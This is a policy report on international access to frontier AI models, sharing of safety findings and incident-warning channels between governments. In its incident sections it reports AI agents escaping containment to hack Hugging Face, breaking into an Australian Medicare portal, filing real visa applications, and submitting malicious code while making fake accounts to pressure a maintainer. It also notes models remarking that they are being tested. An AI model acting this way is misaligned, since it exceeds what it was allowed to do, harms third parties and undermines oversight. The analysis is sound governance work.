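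Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would address Britain's problem in September, when it lost the consent of the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic had cooperated before the White House intervened. Britain could offer its testers' work and promise to send their findings to Washington promptly. In return, the United States could set a time limit on its review and exempt UK AISI by name from any future export order, much as it exempted the trusted partners in June.

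Such a guarantee would probably not be binding, and the suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal shows how a trade dispute can disrupt a non-binding arrangement, but it would still be better than the present position. In September the institute's staff had no agreed date for the American review to end. If the two governments had agreed on a ten-day review, both would have known on the eleventh day that something had gone wrong.

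Narayan's lobbying suggests that the White House is open to persuasion, at least about British testing rather than access for the whole country. What he offered, if anything, is not public. Ministers also hope to make Britain harder to exclude by building up companies that supply parts of the AI supply chain other countries need, such as new kinds of chips. That could eventually give them bargaining power, but it will not help with models due out next year.

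### The November letter and the position in December

UK AISI's directors set out their concerns to Burnham on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors say that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. They believe, though they are highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a further warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful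 systems.

The two passages Burnham read out affect what kind of access is worth having, though neither contains a reference to the September request or a call for a power to compel access. If a company spends months using a model to build its successor, a test in the last weeks before release comes after much of the risk. UK AISI would need to see the model when the company starts to use it internally, which is earlier than any access the UK and US governments have publicly argued about.

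Burnham seemed to have something like this in mind. One of the four principles he put to the committee was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, doubted that the companies would agree, because Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories now thought that governments needed to intervene. But British testers inside an American company would still need Washington's consent, because the June order applied to foreign nationals on American soil, including people who already worked for Anthropic.

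In early December 2026, American developers could apparently share unreleased models with UK AISI again without offending the White House. Neither government seems to have published terms for this, and neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have said whether British testers ever received Mythos 5.1. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency, but for now Britain has no law that would secure its access to models. The Commerce Department lifted the June order without settling whether giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export, so it could make the same argument about another model.

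## What safety information governments can share and what stops them

Once an institute has tested a model, its government has to decide how much to tell its partners. In 2024 the US and UK undertook to share information about all their institutes' activities, but only as national laws and contracts allow. Depending on the kind of information, these limits can exclude most of what a partner would like to know.

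### Six kinds of safety information

| Kind | What a partner gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | It can run the same test and compare scores | Instructions for drawing out a dangerous ability also work for an attacker |
| Aggregate results | It learns roughly how capable a model is without repeating the work | Rivals learn about an unreleased product, or the partner misreads a bare score |
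| Raw transcripts | It can check the grading and spot cheating or faults in the setup | They may contain working attacks or the developer's private instructions |
| Model details | It can judge whether a result is likely to hold for other models | A leak exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, at worst the model's weights |
| Threat reports | It learns who is misusing models and how | A leak reveals sources or alerts the attackers |
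| Incident reports | It can look for the same failure at home | They describe weaknesses that the company may not have fixed |

The easiest results to share, such as success rates, are also the hardest to check, because a partner that sees only the rate can't tell how much the testers' choices affected it. Transcripts, the full logs of what a model did, would usually let the partner tell, but they are among the riskiest things to send.

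Threat reports range from general warnings to technical detail. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies publicly warned leaders to prepare for AI-powered attacks within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. That warning was too general to help a network administrator recognise a particular attacker. SWP's *Europe's Cybersecurity Depends on the United States* argues that without reports from leading American companies, European specialists would lose track of especially advanced attackers and not know where to concentrate their defences.

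The most useful details in an incident report are often the ones that embarrass the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another government could learn more from an account of that delay than from being told only that the hack had happened.

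### The three-tier proposal of 2025

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed a way to sort safety information when deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network, the group of government AI institutes launched in November 2024. Both countries have frontier AI developers, so their institutes know things that most other members do not.

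The information must first be worth sharing. It might build consensus, which spares companies conflicting demands and makes it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest standards. It might build trust in the two institutes, or help other institutes to contribute to research without duplicating it. Thurnherr then asks two questions about the risks, each of which can have the answer yes, no or unclear:

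- Does the information include sensitive material that belongs to a company?
- If it leaked, could it advance research on AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

| Tier | Answers | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | No to both | Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident |
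| "Gray area" | At least one unclear, neither yes | Decide case by case, according to domestic priorities | Preliminary research; detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and capability forecasts; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out; results of later tests |
| "High trust" | Yes to at least one | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; test results before release; access to unreleased models; weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets |

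The first tier contains little that an attacker or a competitor could use. Sharing the British toolkit Inspect, for instance, lets other institutes start testing sooner. Governments can also discuss how much damage counts as an incident, and what it means for an AI system to "cause" one, without revealing anything about an actual case. Thurnherr thinks agreeing on these definitions would make an international reporting system easier to set up.

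The risk of sharing information in the middle tier depends largely on how detailed it is. A full evaluation method may include the techniques testers use to bring out a dangerous ability. A forecast that a coming model will be good at some kind of misuse may give a criminal a reason to steal it. Leaked results can also point attackers to lines of research they had not thought promising. Test results are less sensitive once a model is on sale, though a developer may still resent an institute that shares them without asking.

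The top tier holds material that could do serious damage if the wrong people got it. A detailed report of a break-in at an AI company might show someone else how to steal a model, and results from an unreleased model could help a commercial rival or a hostile state.

The proposal is a sensible guide for a large group, but it doesn't resolve the hardest bilateral decisions. Thurnherr says that top-tier material may be worth sharing with particular allies, but doesn't set terms for doing so. A single "yes" also outweighs any benefit, so an urgent warning about a power grid would land in the same tier as a developer's private dataset. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories need dividing further, and that the answers would change if the institutes gained more power to compel companies, because they would then depend less on goodwill. Thurnherr also warns against sharing so much that every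 institute adopts the same methods and misses the same errors.

### Contracts, trade secrets and freedom of information

A developer may have made UK AISI promise confidentiality in return for early access. Even without such a promise, the institute would have reason to be careful about what it shares because, as Thurnherr points out, a company that loses trust in an institute can withhold information later, and the institute may not know what to ask for.

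Trade secret law also restricts what governments can share. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A CAISI scientist who emailed the design of an unreleased model to a British colleague could be prosecuted.

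The company can remove both obstacles by consenting, and the best time to ask is before testing starts. An access agreement could list the partner governments and the kinds of findings the institute may share with each. Some agreements may already do this, since developers and UK AISI have not published most of the detailed access terms.

Freedom-of-information law is a smaller obstacle, because most sensitive findings fit an exemption. British law has exemptions for information provided in confidence, trade secrets, international relations and material from the intelligence agencies. American law exempts classified records and confidential commercial information. EU law has similar exceptions, but an EU institution that holds another body's unclassified document generally consults that body and then decides itself whether to release it. Senders worry that a foreign official or court may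 decide years later whether to release a document, and that they can only object. Officials can reduce this risk by classifying the information, or by putting less of it in writing, which makes it less useful to the recipient.

### Classification and the originator's control

Only people with a security clearance and a reason to read a classified document can see it. Classification protects findings well, but it can keep them from the institutes. CAISI's mandate, for example, is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the specialists best able to interpret a classified result may not have access to it.

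Intelligence agencies also apply *originator control*, under which the agency that produced a piece of information decides who else may see it. If America's National Security Agency (NSA) gives a report to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British need American permission to send it to the European Commission, and they may be unable to tell their own public much about it. The rule can be frustrating in an emergency, but without it agencies would share far less, because each would also have to trust its partner's partners. The rule would presumably cover the sensitive AI reports that Britain and Canada intend to send through Five Eyes channels.

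The American classification system covers information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, so a company's discovery does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. An American developer might be free to tell UK AISI about a flaw it found itself, subject to export rules and any commitments it has made to the US government. The UK could receive an NSA assessment of the same flaw only with the NSA's approval.

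### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Office's confidentiality duties, by contrast, come from the law that gives it its powers. The Commission first used those powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect what it obtains this way, including trade secrets, source code and information that bears on public or national security.

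Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries, but only under a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with relevant international and trade agreements.

The EU does not appear to have concluded such an arrangement for AI with either the United States or the United Kingdom. It has agreements on protecting classified information with the United States (2007) and the United Kingdom (2020). Those might help if the Commission classified a finding, but the documents developers submit under the Act are mostly confidential business information, which is a separate category. The EU could reach such an arrangement if both sides wanted one. In 2017 it signed a confidentiality commitment with the US Food and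 Drug Administration that covers trade secrets in reports of medicine inspections.

The words "regulatory authorities" create another difficulty, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI regulates anyone. The Commission could perhaps read the phrase broadly, or send information to a regulator in either institute's government, but a cautious lawyer would want the arrangement to name the institutes. Until it does, the EU AI Office can still discuss its methods, publish general findings and share material with the developer's consent. Article 78 also preserves the Commission's existing rights and duties on issuing warnings, so confidentiality would not necessarily prevent it from alerting another country to a danger. The Commission would find it much harder to support the alert with a developer's documents.

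### One finding, several routes

Suppose the unreleased American model in the power grid case helps with the attack by exploiting an unknown flaw in one make of control equipment. UK AISI can decide separately which parts of the finding to keep secret.

| Part of the finding | Who needs it | Route | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general design of the test | Other institutes | Publication or ordinary contact between institutes | Testers leave out the steps that draw out the dangerous ability |
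| The way around the safeguards | The developer | Direct report from the institute | Partners get it only with the developer's consent |
| The equipment flaw | The manufacturer, then grid operators | The NCSC and its foreign counterparts | Public advice may have to wait for a repair |
| The warning that a model can now do this | Washington, Ottawa and other allies | Five Eyes channels | The originator controls onward sharing |
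| The full transcripts | A few cleared specialists | Reading at a secure site | They contain a working attack and company secrets |
| The model's design and release date | Washington | The company itself | Trade secrets |

A grid operator in Spain could then repair its equipment without learning that an AI model had found the flaw. The company can tell the US government about its own model, so British testers don't have to break a promise. The European Commission would fare worst, because it would probably see the repair advice but might hear nothing about the model until the company was ready to sell it in the EU.

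Splitting the finding also creates problems. A manufacturer that hears only about an obscure flaw may delay the repair because it doesn't know that anyone with the model could soon exploit it. One part can also reveal another. If only one American company is about to release a model, a warning about "an unreleased model" identifies the company. UK AISI would have to consider what each recipient could work out from the other parts, and tell the manufacturer at least that the repair was urgent.

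### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The British and American governments faced a real case like this in early December. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement mentions no other government.

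The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They may have given officials a more alarming assessment in private, according to an Axios report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*. The two accounts are compatible, because an attack that needs far more computing power is not an immediate threat.

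Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms in current use. As one would expect under originator control, he would not name the algorithms, and he said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

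It is less clear when the British heard and how much they learned. The NCSC issued its own advice on 2 December, the same day as the NSA's public warning, which suggests that it had some notice. Whitehouse's confidence that the discovery was valid could mean that British specialists had examined the method, or that they trusted the NSA's judgement. The information reached the NCSC through an intelligence relationship much older than the AI institutes, and there is no public sign that UK AISI or CAISI passed on any of it.

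The evidence for other allies is thinner. SecurityWeek's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that Australian agencies also urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Australia belongs to Five Eyes, but neither fact establishes what Washington had told it. Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026) reported that the European Commission said a day after the American warning that it shared the concerns, and that German authorities did not rule out shortening their own deadlines. Both could have reacted this way after reading the public warning.

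In *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, Clark and Roussi (2026) found that European officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of Europe's security. This suggests that at least some of them could not check the findings. The Commission's power to demand documents may not have helped, because the findings came from unreleased models, where the Act is weakest.

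The US government may also have discoveries of its own to share, in addition to the companies'. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had spent months using AI to examine cryptographic standards and was keeping the results secret. The newspaper also reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research and leave further work to a small, closed team. Neither company announced a pause. If more of this work does move to that team, foreign governments will depend even more on what the NSA chooses to tell them.

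The secrecy made the public warning confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards on 30 November. Two days later, the NSA urged a faster move to those standards because of a different discovery. *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* (Robinson, 2026) notes that the American agencies' joint statement that day named no company. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Whitehouse had to explain to journalists that the two discoveries were unrelated.

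In July Anthropic had published details of two other cryptographic weaknesses. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither affected any system then in use. The December findings concerned algorithms that people already rely on, and publishing the method could have helped attackers before organisations replaced those algorithms.

### Whether sharing spreads the danger

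The simplest objection to sharing is that each additional reader might leak or misuse the information, and it is a strong objection when the information is a working method of attack. Even a vague hint can help an expert attacker by revealing that there is something to find. Officials who declined to name the weak algorithms in December had a good reason, since the names alone would have shown other researchers where to look.

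However, withholding information about a flaw protects people only if nobody else finds it. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They also argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding similar flaws. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts think controls on such research would harm national security. Their argument is about research, but it also applies to sharing with partners, because an ally that was never warned will have lost months of preparation if an adversary finds the flaw.

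Both sides of this argument are partly right, because governments can often share advice on defending against an attack without revealing how to carry it out. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old version. But it needs to know how urgent the work is, and partial information may not show that. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The difference may only reflect how much longer a country needs than a company, but a government that has not seen the findings can't easily tell.

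Governments can't respond to every finding by updating software. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a foreign health ministry could use a warning to tighten controls on materials or prepare medical supplies, but it would rarely need the test transcript. The case for keeping the details secret is strongest for findings like this and weakest for flaws in widely used equipment, because the people repairing it need to know exactly what is wrong.

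A government that withholds information for safety reasons also needs its partner to believe that safety is the real reason. Once each side suspects the other's motives, such a refusal looks much like political pressure. In 1973 Henry Kissinger told the NSA to stop sharing signals intelligence with its British counterpart to pressure London over the Middle East, as The Cipher Brief recounts. More recently, Dutch intelligence chiefs said they had held some information back from the Americans, according to Fair Observer.

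A government could limit both dangers by letting a few cleared specialists from a partner country examine a finding at a secure site and report only whether it is real and how urgent it is. Their government could then act without holding a copy of the attack. Britain's cyber agency has already vouched for the December discovery without publishing details. The European Commission could seek a similar arrangement through national agencies such as Germany's, though the US government would have to agree to give them access.

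## How an urgent warning travels from a company to a foreign government

A government may be free to share a finding but still share it too late. If an AI agent has already broken into computers in another country, the people who run those computers need to be warned within hours, and they usually work for neither the company nor its government.

The warning passes through six stages. The company detects the problem and then reports it to its own government. Officials there carry out *triage*, which means checking that the report is credible, judging how serious it is and choosing who should handle it. They then decide whether to tell a partner government. If they do, the partner has to receive the warning and act on it. In the follow-up, both sides correct their early mistakes and look for the same failure elsewhere. Some laws now cover the company's report, but the later stages depend mostly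 on channels that governments built for intelligence officers, police and cyber specialists.

### Detection and the company's report

Reporting deadlines generally start when the company discovers an incident, so they do little about slow detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so even a 24-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by only a few days.

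The table gives the main duties as they stood in late 2026, with two state laws that follow in 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | Binding, with fines |
| EU code of practice | The same incidents, graded by type | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | Developers choose whether to sign |
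| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Binding |
| US task force, 9 October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still in design | No stated penalty or means of enforcement |
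| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities | Binding from the start of 2027 |

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the Act. Its reporting deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, and signatories should send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over. For a company that has not signed, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay".

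California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets short reporting deadlines but a high threshold for what must be reported. For example, a loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition. The New York and Illinois laws will keep that definition almost unchanged. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying the law to matter well beyond the state, which is plausible because many leading developers are based there.

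The American federal requirement sounds the strictest but has the weakest legal basis. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications through the department's live website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the practice version failed to load. The next day the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or enforcement mechanism.

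Seven weeks later Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. The October requirement is therefore best understood as a White House demand. Companies have reason to comply anyway, because the Commerce Department showed in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw two models at a few hours' notice.

In mid-October the force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports a timetable that would end in February 2027 if it began with the force's first meeting. Until the process exists, a company knows that it should report at once but may not know which office to call.

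The most detailed American text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency). It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, including preserving evidence, notifying the government and coordinating with anyone affected. NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt them. Its central term, "control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past its operator's limits or weaken human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also provides channels for reporting near-misses, which are events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

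This covers much more than the state laws do, but it excludes cases in which an adversary directs the agent. For example, if a criminal hides instructions in a web page that turn an agent against a British hospital, the guidance does not count that as a control incident. This definition helps researchers who study why models misbehave. But the hospital would need the same warning whether or not an adversary directed the agent, so a channel between governments should carry warnings about both kinds of incident.

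A binding federal duty to report might take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies in 2022, but the rule implementing it was still waiting for White House review in November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The planned deadlines are 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026).

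None of the duties in the table requires anyone to warn a foreign government, so a company could meet every deadline without the country under attack being told. California's law lets state officials pass reports to the federal government but doesn't mention other countries. The EU AI Office needs a confidentiality arrangement before it can give a developer's documents to a regulator outside the Union, and Britain has no reporting duty for developers.

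### Triage and the choice of a desk

Officials who receive a report must first decide what kind of event it is, and the company's own description may mislead them. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood its July incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (methods their developer did not want) to solve hard tasks. A cyber agency told about a break-in will try to fix the vulnerability, while an AI institute told about misaligned behaviour will want to know whether other models do the same. An urgent warning should usually go to both, so that the victim can repair its systems and others who run similar models can learn what caused the incident.

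Several US government offices might now receive the report. The October guidance names three agencies, the task force is designing its own process under a Pentagon official, and Anthropic reported the visa applications to the department whose website was involved. Having several offices is reasonable for domestic purposes, but each additional one makes it less clear who should alert the British government. Unless one office is given that job, each may assume that another has done it.

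Severity ratings are also hard to compare. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and scores, so one company's "high" may be another's "moderate". The agencies list severity scoring among the areas for future work. It would be more useful to grade the urgency of warnings between governments by what the recipient has to do: act within hours, act within days, or read for information. A warning about an agent active inside a grid operator's network calls for action within hours, even if the agent has done no damage, while one about a visa form that no official processed is for information only.

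### What exists between governments

An urgent warning can reach a partner government through several international routes, but governments built most of them for other purposes.

| Route | What is documented | Limits for an urgent AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes channels between Britain and Canada | A written intention, from October 2026, to use them for sensitive AI reports | A general promise about sensitive reports, not an emergency procedure |
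| American and British cyber agencies | The NSA told Britain's NCSC about the cryptographic weaknesses made public in December 2026 | The public doesn't know how quickly, and the NSA controls who else may hear |
| Police contact points under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Round-the-clock contacts in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and most EU countries | They exist to help criminal investigations |
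| A dedicated US–UK channel for AI | None in the published undertakings of 2024 and 2025 | A proposal at most |
| A dedicated US–EU channel for AI | None in the dialogue of 2024 | A proposal at most |

Nothing public shows that the United States has a rapid channel for AI incidents with either Britain or the European Union. Officials may have private arrangements, and British and American cyber specialists talk often. But the published texts contain no named AI contact, deadline or agreed trigger for a warning. The United States has publicly agreed an AI incident channel with China, a much less likely partner.

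The Five Eyes route is probably the fastest for a serious warning to a member, because the secure networks already exist and cleared staff are on duty. But the engineer who must switch off a server at a power company normally has no security clearance. If the warning went from London to Ottawa, the Canadian agency would have to write a second version for that engineer and ask the British to approve it.

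To speed up sharing, intelligence agencies put a releasable summary below a line in the original report. If the sender writes "disconnect this type of server and keep its logs" below the line, the recipient can pass that on at once. The summary takes the sender a few extra minutes to write and may save the recipient several hours.

The police network has round-the-clock contacts, but it exists to investigate crimes. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American law on hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and it is hard to identify such a person when a model acted by itself. A police officer who received the warning might reasonably reply that no crime had occurred. Cyber agencies are better recipients because they don't need a suspect before they help a victim.

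The EU is outside Five Eyes, so warnings reach it by less direct routes. An American agency trying to stop an attack in Spain would probably do better to call the Spanish cyber authorities first, since they can contact the operator and alert their counterparts in other member states. The EU AI Office would still need the warning, because it can order a developer to act, but its copy could arrive an hour later without much harm.

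### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to May, when agents in a test environment began using an internal software store called Artifactory to communicate with one another. Early in July, agents compromised the store and caused an outage. They then used a different, previously unknown flaw in it to leave their isolated environment, reach the internet and attack Hugging Face. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on them.

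Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly, in mid-July. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own pre-release models had caused it (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). On 23 July, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). There is no public sign that Washington warned any other government, though the incident was already public by then.

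OpenAI also notified the EU AI Office. California's officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Lawyers disagree about whether European law required the notice. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that this incident met the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it killed or injured nobody, did not disrupt critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

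Fischer and Presta write that the Office judged OpenAI's notice insufficient and opened an investigation, which in the autumn seems to have consisted mainly of written questions. A rapid channel would have been most useful in early July, after the outage and before the agents reached Hugging Face. No law in the table required a report then. The American guidance on near-misses would now encourage one, but it came out three months later.

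### The intrusion into Australian government systems

The best documented case is from Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November in response to a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

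| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
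| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and two national cybersecurity offices have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian, is the source for when the Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, heard about the break-in and when OpenAI first received a reply. Those two dates are therefore less certain than the others. Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

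More than half of the delay in sending the email passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found the intrusion only because it was reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited 29 days to send the email. OpenAI later said it had wanted to give the Australians a full explanation once its investigation was complete, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

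The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, which the agency checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability", so staff reasonably decided to test first whether the vulnerability was real, but they took three more days, including a weekend, to begin. The email also disclosed that an OpenAI model had found and used the flaw, but the AI Safety Institute didn't receive it for nine days.

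OpenAI had other ways to reach the Australian government. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and that Altman did not mention the hack. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then complained to Altman directly about the late disclosure and described the hack in a speech at the United Nations. By then the government thought the agent might also have affected three other systems.

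OpenAI sent the first warning directly to an Australian agency without going through American officials, which should have been the quickest route. Australia also belongs to Five Eyes and had signed an agreement with UK AISI in May, but neither arrangement could help while only OpenAI employees knew about the intrusion. If OpenAI had told the US government in August and an American agency had called the Signals Directorate the same day, the Australians could have started almost a month earlier.

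### The July incident during a British test

In the third case, a government body rather than a company was running the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

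The two main parties published their analyses in October, roughly three months after the test. It is harder to establish when the institute told Anthropic, when the maintainer learned that the accounts were fake, and whether anyone told the US government before telling the public. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the private warnings were prompt.

The duties in the table would have helped little, because they fall on developers. UK AISI was neither the developer nor the victim, and Anthropic was not running the test. Similar confusion could follow any test by an outside organisation. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked. An agreement between two governments could partly fix this by requiring each institute to report incidents in its own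 tests to the developer, the victim and the partner government.

UK AISI's follow-up was more useful than a bare notice. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. A partner running similar tests could learn not to rely on a written instruction as its safeguard. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also mentioned being tested more often, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

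### Where 72 hours can go

The weeks of delay in the Australian case make it hard to see where individual hours were lost, so an invented example is clearer. At noon on a Friday in Washington, which is 5 p.m. in London, an agent in an American company's internal test breaks into a server that engineers use to maintain British electricity substations. The company does not want to hide the break-in, and every official acts in good faith.

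| Step | Hour reached with ordinary handling | Time taken | Hour reached with a prepared channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's monitoring flags the agent | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| An engineer stops the agent and confirms the break-in | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Lawyers and executives agree to report it | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| The company sends its report to Washington | 27 | 1 | 10 |
| An American official reads the report | 45 | 18 | 11 |
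| Agencies find it credible and agree who is in charge | 53 | 8 | 12 |
| They decide to tell London and send a message | 59 | 6 | 12 |
| A British official reads the message | 64 | 5 | 13 |
| The NCSC works out who runs the server | 68 | 4 | 15 |
| The operator disconnects the server | 72 | 4 | 17 |

With ordinary handling, the operator disconnects the server at 5 p.m. on Monday. For 23 of the 72 hours, the warning sits unread in an inbox, first in Washington over the weekend and then in London before the working day. The company's lawyers and executives take another 12 hours. Analysis of what the agent did accounts for little of the delay.

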